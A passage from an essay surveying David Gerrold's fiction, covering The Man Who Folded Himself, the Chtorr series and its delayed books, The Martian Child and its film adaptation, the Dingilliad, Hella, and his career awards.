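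In *Questioning Defaults in David Gerrold’s The Man Who Folded Himself* (2019), the novelist S.L. Huang recalled picking the book off a library shelf at MIT around the turn of the millennium because of its title. Huang did not know that Gerrold was gay and did not think of the novel as gay fiction. To Huang, it was the kind of science fiction that follows one invention to every possible conclusion, and a man who keeps meeting himself would obviously try sex with himself too. Huang realized only years later how many authors would have avoided this. Huang contrasted the novel with Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, written at almost the same time, which treats homosexuality as an unnatural condition that the characters are happy to escape.

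### Awards and criticism

*The Man Who Folded Himself* was nominated for the 1973 Nebula and the 1974 Hugo for best novel, according to Uchronia, an online bibliography of alternate history. The Hugo went to Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama*.

The British novelist Christopher Priest reviewed the book in the magazine *Vector* in 1974. He called it "polished, readable, clever" but found it lacking even rudimentary characterization or originality, and predicted that it would probably win a Nebula. He thought Gerrold had unintentionally repeated, less well, two stories by Robert A. Heinlein, "By His Bootstraps" (1941) and "'—All You Zombies—'" (1959), whose hero is both of his own parents. Gerrold's work had accidentally resembled Heinlein's before, when he wrote about tribbles that were similar to Heinlein's flat cats. This resemblance is less damaging, because Heinlein's two stories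 are closed loops in which nothing can change, while most of what happens to Daniel depends on change being possible.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Time Paradoxes* calls the book "notable if silly", an attempt to fit every possible paradox into one story. Elsewhere the encyclopedia complains of "jerky, short-sentenced prose", though that style suits a young man's diary. It also sums up Daniel's love life as "an orgy of reciprocal narcissism". Like the encyclopedia, couchtomoon finds Daniel self-absorbed, but points out that he never seems happy. When an old Daniel dies at the party, the younger one becomes obsessed with his own death. Gerrold can hardly have meant this as an ideal way to live.

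The encyclopedia also says that this novel and *Moonstar Odyssey* look sexually liberated but fall back on "more traditional readings of human morality". The claim has some merit, since Daniel ends up raising a son in 1950s America. Gerrold told *Lightspeed* that in the last lines Daniel accepts his responsibility to make wise choices.

Gerrold later revised the novel. The 2003 edition mentions the destruction of the World Trade Center. The electronic version that couchtomoon read begins in 2005 instead of 1975, and couchtomoon would have preferred the original. Daniel has great trouble admitting that he wants another man, which is harder to believe of a student in 2005.

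### An invasion without an army

*The War Against the Chtorr* begins after plagues have killed about 60 percent of humanity. As the survivors try to rebuild, they notice strange plants and animals from an older world. Like the tribbles, which only ate grain, these are invasive species, but they are so aggressive that they displace Earth's own species wherever they settle. People call them Chtorrans, after the noise made by the deadliest of them, a huge worm that eats human beings.

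The invasion comes without a fleet or a demand for surrender. The characters assume that someone planned it, perhaps by seeding the Earth from space, but in four books they never find out who. The Chtorrans build, farm, set traps and sing, yet the scientists cannot tell whether they are intelligent or acting on instinct. Something worse may be waiting for the Earth to become habitable for it, or the ecology itself may be the invader. This uncertainty makes the war hard to fight. Soldiers can destroy a nest of worms, but the rest of the ecology keeps spreading.

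American politics makes the war against the Chtorr even harder to fight. After two nuclear ultimatums, treaties have forced the United States to cut its armed forces, accept bans on certain weapons and pay reparations, so it develops new weapons in secret.

The narrator, Jim McCarthy, starts out as a half-trained researcher with a squad that clears worm nests in Colorado. In *A Matter for Men* (1983) he takes specimens to Denver, the new capital, where the army shows a live worm to foreign dignitaries. It breaks loose and kills several of them before Jim can stop it. He later works out that a secret military group planned the massacre, and his own death in it, to make other countries take the invasion seriously, and he joins the group.

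Each later book adds to the ecology. In *A Day for Damnation* (1984) Jim finds creatures shaped like humanoid rabbits living among the worms and tries to communicate with them. He seems to be succeeding until he learns that they worship the worms and that the worms eat them. He also studies herds of people reduced to animal intelligence. He joins one to understand them, and his colleagues barely manage to bring him back. In *A Rage for Revenge* (1989) he falls in with a cult that regards the Chtorrans as guests entitled to take whatever they need, including human lives.

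*A Season for Slaughter* sends him to the Amazon in an airship that the army has painted to look like a giant worm. The disguise fools Chtorran stingflies, which try to lay eggs in the airship, chew countless tiny holes in its helium chambers and bring it down. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates this fourth book to 1992 in its article but to 1989 in its checklist, which looks like a slip. Other accounts imply 1993.

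Jim is bisexual. He sometimes sleeps with Ted Jackson, his fellow researcher in the first book, and he marries Elizabeth "Lizard" Tirelli, an army officer, on board the airship. Unlike the love affair between men in *The Man Who Folded Himself*, Jim's relationship with Ted is not required by the story's premise.

### Heinlein and self-help

According to the encyclopedia, Gerrold's writing lost some of its freshness in the 1980s and relied more heavily on older science fiction. It describes the Chtorr books as violent action mixed with "countercultural personal empowerment riffs à la Robert A Heinlein".

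Gerrold has more or less admitted the series' debt to *Starship Troopers*, Heinlein's 1959 novel about infantrymen fighting alien "Bugs". In *David Gerrold*, an interview with the writer JG Faherty for the Horror Writers Association that evidently dates from 2014, he said it would be easy to call the books a spin-off of the novel. He couldn't choose between it and Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* as the book that had influenced him most. But unlike Gerrold's humans, Heinlein's infantry know whom they are fighting, because the Bugs have soldiers and commanders. H. P. Lovecraft's "The Colour Out of Space", in which something from a meteorite slowly poisons a farm and everyone on it, may be a closer model for the ecology. Gerrold found Lovecraft's style a chore but told Faherty that this story had influenced the series.

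Gerrold included the self-help deliberately. *A Rage for Revenge* alternates between the cult and a course called Mode Training, in which a harsh instructor, Daniel Foreman, teaches people to recognize and change their mental habits so they can fight the Chtorr. Gerrold evidently modeled the course on the human potential movement, particularly commercial trainings such as Werner Erhard's est and John Hanley's Lifespring. He told Faherty that he had often talked with the trainers, and described their method as "zen delivered with a fire hose". He conceded that a lot of bad behavior had tainted the trainings, but thought science fiction had neglected the question behind them, whether people can train themselves to become a species that does not need war.

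That gives the lectures a purpose in a series about a war, though they are still long for readers who mainly want to read about the worms. Heinlein also interrupted *Starship Troopers* for classroom lessons on civic duty, so Gerrold may have borrowed the lectures from him as well as the soldiers. Gerrold puts the course next to the cult, which at least lets the reader see how similar methods can turn people into followers.

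Faherty called the Chtorr series "nearly required reading for any science fiction fan". In *Belated Reviews PS#28*, Dani Zweig considered *The Man Who Folded Himself* Gerrold's most interesting book, but attributed most of his visibility to the Chtorr series. Gerrold regards the series as optimistic because the people in it never give up.

### The missing books

Zweig joked that *The War Against the Chtorr* was ongoing only in the Looking Glass sense, "the more you go on, the further you are from the end". Gerrold had planned a trilogy and expected a quick, easy adventure story, but he now plans seven books. When he began to work out how the alien species depended on one another, every detail required others. He used the African migrations to explain the problem to Faherty. The herds follow the grass, which follows the rain, and the predators time their breeding to the herds, while dung beetles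 help the grass to grow. Gerrold said a novelist cannot include all of that, "not even in seven books", and can only offer snapshots.

The encyclopedia lists the fifth book as *A Method for Madness*, from Tor in 2011, with a note that Gerrold or his publishers had announced and withdrawn various publication dates. When Faherty interviewed him, Gerrold had written more than 250,000 of an expected 300,000 words and hoped to have the book on sale at the 2015 World Science Fiction Convention. Two large sections in the middle were still missing. He was telling the story out of order, in a style he called "First Person Psychotic", and said that arranging the pieces would be the hard part. He also admitted to "perfectionist's block".

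In June 2015 the fifth Chtorr book was expected that September, but at the end of August Gerrold had only just given a first draft to test readers. On 14 March 2017 he announced that the fifth book would be *A Nest for Nightmares* and the sixth *A Method for Madness*, and that both were nearly complete. HARLIE is due to appear in *A Nest for Nightmares*. Gerrold may have split the huge manuscript in two. Neither book had come out by October 2025, more than thirty years after *A Season for Slaughter*, and readers were evidently still waiting in late 2026.

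## The Martian Child, its awards and the later books

Gerrold finally won a Hugo and a Nebula with "The Martian Child," a novelette about a writer who adopts a boy who says he is a Martian. The story, which has hardly any science fiction in it, appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in September 1994. Gerrold expanded it into a novel in 2002, and New Line Cinema released a film, with John Cusack as the father, in November 2007.

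### What Gerrold took from life

In *Trek Writer David Gerrold Looks Back*, Gerrold says that after he left *Star Trek* he decided to write only the books he wanted to write and to adopt a son. He wrote the novelette "The Martian Child" in 1993, during his first year as a father.

The narrator, a single man who writes science fiction for a living, adopts eight-year-old Dennis, who says he is a Martian implanted in a human body. The father begins to wonder whether this could be true. He talks to his friends, searches his journals and asks on internet forums about other Martian children. Gerrold hints that Dennis may be right, but nothing in the story rules out an ordinary explanation. Eventually the father realizes that he loves Dennis whether or not he is a Martian, and Dennis makes a "Martian wish" to be human so that he can stay.

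Gerrold got the idea for the story at a party, according to *The Martian Child, a Love Story* (2007), a blog article based on an interview with him. A mother mentioned that her little girl thought she was a Martian. Gerrold thought it would be funny if his son were one too, but the boy said he was not. "That screwed up a beautiful story idea," Gerrold recalled, so he wrote the story as if the boy had said yes. He and his son really had played at wishing for green lights and home runs, and a conversation about whether wishes can run out went into the story.

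Gerrold told Oshiro that 90 percent of the story is how it happened, with only a line or two of dialogue changed for effect. Since he had invented the boy's claim to be a Martian, that figure must describe the scenes better than the plot. He also said that the finished story was "sloppy, badly structured" and did not seem to have a real ending. Unlike "The Trouble with Tribbles", where the poisoned grain leads to the spy and the plot closes neatly, "The Martian Child" never settles whether Dennis is a Martian, because a human boy could make his last wish just as easily. Gerrold came to see the story as "one long internal conversation about coming to terms with being a parent". Read that way, it does end, when the father no longer needs to know whether Dennis is a Martian.

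### Why science fiction readers voted for it

Publishers did not know what to do with "The Martian Child" because it did not quite fit science fiction or any other genre. In *No Gaydar Required*, a film column for *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, Maio (2008) credits Kristine Kathryn Rusch, then the magazine's editor, with taking it. Enthusiastic letters began to arrive within two weeks of publication.

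The novelette "The Martian Child" won the 1994 Nebula in its category, presented in New York on 22 April 1995, according to SFWA's *1994 Nebula Awards*. It won the Hugo that August at the World Science Fiction Convention in Glasgow, where members cast 744 valid ballots. It also came first among novelettes in the 1995 readers' poll of the trade newspaper *Locus*. By Locus's own account, that poll usually draws more voters than the Hugos and Nebulas combined. The Science Fiction Awards Database also lists a HOMer Award, chosen by members of a CompuServe forum, but no awards for the 2002 novel. Gerrold has not won another Hugo or Nebula.

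In his piece *Martian Child*, the science fiction writer John Varley called the Hugo and Nebula "a little odd" for a story that is not really science fiction, though he admitted he had not read it. The story faced strong competition for the Hugo. The finalists it beat included two stories by Ursula K. Le Guin and one by Greg Egan, according to the Hugo Awards' *1995 Hugo Awards*.

"The Martian Child" won its awards partly because ordinary readers and writers chose the winners and could vote for whatever had moved them. The Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, which has a jury, only shortlisted the story. In Ventrella's *Interview with Hugo and Nebula Award Winning Author David Gerrold* (2013), Gerrold attributed the story's success to parents who recognized the experience of falling in love with their own child.

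That would have worked in any magazine, but science fiction readers had another reason to like the story. *The Warm Equations* (Westfahl, 2007), a review of the film for *Locus Online*, describes a familiar idea behind Gerrold's story, that science fiction is the literature of the outsider. Lonely children take comfort in imagining that they are aliens, and some of them grow up to write about aliens. "The Martian Child" puts such a child and such a writer in the same house. The story also gained from appearing in *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, whose readers are used to stories in which the strange child turns out to be telling the truth.

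### The novel

Tor had published Gerrold's books for young readers and wanted more from him, so he expanded the novelette into a 190-page novel. He added more about the daily difficulty of raising Dennis, and the Northridge earthquake, which damages the narrator's home. Other science fiction writers, whom he names as friends, come to help.

Gerrold also made clear that the narrator, who shares his name, is gay, which he had left unstated in the novelette. Maio thought this deepened the story by giving the father another reason to fear being judged unfit and by bringing him closer to a boy who feels alien. But Gerrold did not make it the subject of the book. Within the first ten pages, according to a review in Miami New Times, he writes that being a gay adoptive father "wasn't an issue".

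The Publishers Weekly review of *The Martian Child* took the novel to be meant for the adoptive parents of troubled children. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it "larded with sentimentality" but suggests that it may be Gerrold's most sustained novel. Westfahl also admired it, but thought that one of its main themes was what a wonderful person David Gerrold is, and that somebody else should have been telling him so. A first-person story about a man's devotion to his son can hardly avoid this problem. In Maxwell's *Interview With an Author*, for the Los Angeles Public Library, Gerrold said that *The Martian Child* was probably his best book.

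### The film and the straight widower

Menno Meyjes directed the film, from a script by Seth E. Bass and Jonathan Tolins. They renamed the father David Gordon and made Dennis, played by Bobby Coleman, much odder. In the novel he misbehaves in ordinary ways, lying, fighting and getting suspended from school. In the film he hides from the sun in a cardboard box, covers himself in sunblock and wears a weight belt to hold himself down. Dennis waits on a park bench for the Martians to collect him in the novel, but in the film he climbs onto a high ledge and his father has to rescue him.

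Gerrold told Ventrella that he enjoyed the film enormously where it stayed true to the love between father and son. He thought the sunblock and weight belts were unnecessary. He would rather have kept the "pickled mongoose" sequence, in which Dennis learns to tell jokes, because he felt it showed the core of the relationship.

Most of the objections were about the father, who is a straight widower in the film. A female friend named Harlee, presumably after Gerrold's fictional computer HARLIE, keeps dropping by. San Vicente complained of Hollywood's "de-gaying process" in *Deep Inside Hollywood* (2004), as soon as the change became known and three years before the film came out. The novelette doesn't mention the father's sexuality, which gives the screenwriters a possible defense, but they could also have left it unmentioned instead of giving him a dead wife and a possible girlfriend.

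Gerrold was disappointed by the change but defended the film. Shortly before its release, he said that he had no problem with a straight David, because the story was about children who need homes and being gay was "a very minor point" in the novel. He joked that it was important to show that straight people can be just as good parents as gay people. But the bereavement bothered him. He said that people should not adopt to fill a hole in their own lives, and that anyone who wants a child because of grief is not ready for one.

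Maio replied that everyone already knows straight men can be good fathers, but many people still doubt that gay men can be. She asked why, if David's sexuality did not matter, he could not be gay. She wanted gay characters in stories that were not about homosexuality. Gerrold had wanted the same when he wrote "Blood and Fire" for *Star Trek*. He had fought for the gay couple in that script, but this time he accepted the loss, evidently because he cared most about getting a film made about a child who needed a parent.

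PopMatters, in *This 'Child' Should Have Stayed in Space*, objected instead that replacing the father's homosexuality with grief removed the parallel between him and Dennis. This is harder to answer than the complaint about cowardice because it concerns how the story works. A widower is lonely because his wife died, but a gay man of Gerrold's generation may have grown up feeling, like Dennis, that he belonged to another species. Gerrold told Oshiro that in his youth people considered gay people monsters, "and then I discovered I was one of those monsters".

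The film earned about $9.4 million worldwide, a disappointing result if the studio had hoped that a straight hero would bring in a large audience. Reviews were mixed. *'Martian Child' all too earthbound*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the film as trying to be *About a Boy* and not coming close.

### Imagination as the remedy or the problem

Westfahl could accept a straight David, though he thought the change showed a lack of courage. He was more troubled by the film's treatment of David's profession. In the novel, Gerrold writes science fiction to work out his feelings of estrangement, and he discusses *When HARLIE Was One* as an example. His imagination also helps him understand Dennis. The film's David Gordon is best known for *Dracoban*, a violent space adventure that his publisher wants to turn into "Harry bloody Potter in space". He cannot finish the sequel, so he writes a realistic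 book about Dennis instead.

Gerrold's narrator therefore expresses himself by writing science fiction, while Gordon has to stop writing it before he can say anything that matters to him. Westfahl saw the same reversal elsewhere in the film. Gordon tells the social workers that fantasy is a way of coping, but in the plot it is an escape that he and Dennis must both give up. Dennis has to renounce Mars more firmly than he does in the novel. Gordon has only an agent and a publisher who want money from him, instead of the friends who help after the earthquake in the novel. Westfahl wished that Gordon had taken Dennis to a science fiction convention, where the boy would not have stood out.

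The argument holds for the novel and the film, but it fits Gerrold's experience less well. He told Oshiro that the science fiction in "The Martian Child" was almost negligible. He had put aside spaceships to write about his son, as Gordon does, and the story brought him the awards that his stories about spaceships had not. But unlike Gordon, he published it in a science fiction magazine and went back to writing about other planets.

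### The Dingilliad and *Worlds of Wonder*

Tor had already published the Dingilliad, a trilogy named after the Dingillian family with a pun on the *Iliad*. The first book, *Jumping Off the Planet*, came out in 2000. *Bouncing Off the Moon* followed in 2001 and *Leaping to the Stars* in 2002. A resourceful teenager and his brothers leave Earth, and the family tries to start again elsewhere. HARLIE also appears in the story.

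Gerrold meant the trilogy as "a reinvention of the Heinlein juvenile", the kind of space adventure that Robert A. Heinlein wrote for young readers in the 1940s and 1950s. He had discovered science fiction at nine through one of these, *Rocket Ship Galileo*. Another, *The Rolling Stones*, the source of the flat cats, also follows a family through space. Gerrold's family is less harmonious, and the Encyclopedia notes the children's trouble with their mysterious father. *Jumping Off the Planet* won a Golden Duck award for young adult science fiction and a Gaylactic Spectrum Award, which honors work on gay themes that Heinlein could hardly have included in a children's book in the 1950s.

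*Worlds of Wonder* (2001), Gerrold's guide to writing science fiction and fantasy, collects what he had learned from the best writers in the field. In an interview with Ventrella, he said he would tell beginners to quit, because anyone who only gets angry may have the determination to continue.

### *Hella* and after

Gerrold returned to the Dingillians in *Hella* (2020). He told Maxwell that he wanted to see where the family ended up. He also said that *Terra Nova*, a television series about colonists in the age of the dinosaurs, had frustrated him. It lasted one season and, he felt, paid too little attention to how people would set up a civilization there.

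He designed the planet Hella so that huge animals could plausibly live on it. It is larger than Earth but contains less iron, and its lower density gives it weaker surface gravity, so animals can grow bigger before they become too heavy to support themselves. The oxygen-rich atmosphere also helps them. A tilted axis and an elongated orbit produce violent weather. He based the ecology on African elephants, which enlarge water holes that other animals then use, and on the migrating herds that churn and fertilize the grassland. He had used the same migrations to explain why the Chtorr books were taking so long, but he finished the book about Hella.

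*Hella* is told from the point of view of a neurodivergent young person. Gerrold said this was the real fun of writing the book, though some readers had a problem with the viewpoint. His first draft sat on his computer for a couple of years with an ending he disliked. Betsy Wollheim, his editor at DAW, suggested that he rethink it, and he credited her with making the book better.

He has since become more prolific, though the fifth Chtorr book is still delayed. *Praxis* came out in 2024. In 2025, the year he turned 81, he published its sequel, *Praxis II: Praxis Makes Permanent*, along with *The Man Without a Planet*, *Here There Be Lawyers*, *The Boy Who Was Girl* and *The Girl Who Was Silver*.

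### Career honors

*Fantasy & Science Fiction* devoted part of its September/October 2016 issue to Gerrold. Finlay (2016), in *Editorial*, traces these special author issues back to one for Theodore Sturgeon in 1962. By Finlay's count there had been fifteen, for writers including Ray Bradbury, Isaac Asimov and Stephen King. F&SF announced Gerrold's as the first since 2007. His issue contained a short memoir, an essay by Rusch and two new novellas. Black Gate's *September/October Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction Now on Sale* gives their titles as "The Further Adventures of Mr. Costello", which alludes to a Sturgeon story, and "The Dunsmuir Horror", which evidently plays on Lovecraft's "The Dunwich Horror".

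The Baltimore Science Fiction Society gave Gerrold the 2022 Robert A. Heinlein Award, which honors writing that inspires the human exploration of space. Balticon's *2022 Robert A. Heinlein Award Winner* cites his whole body of work, particularly his young adult novels about space travel and his writing for *Star Trek*. Yoji Kondo, a friend of the Heinleins, founded the award. The Heinlein Society's *Balticon 56 Report* (2022) describes Beatrice Kondo presenting Gerrold with the medallion that May. In 2026 San Diego Comic-Con gave him an Inkpot Award, which recognizes contributions to comics, science fiction, film, television and related fields.
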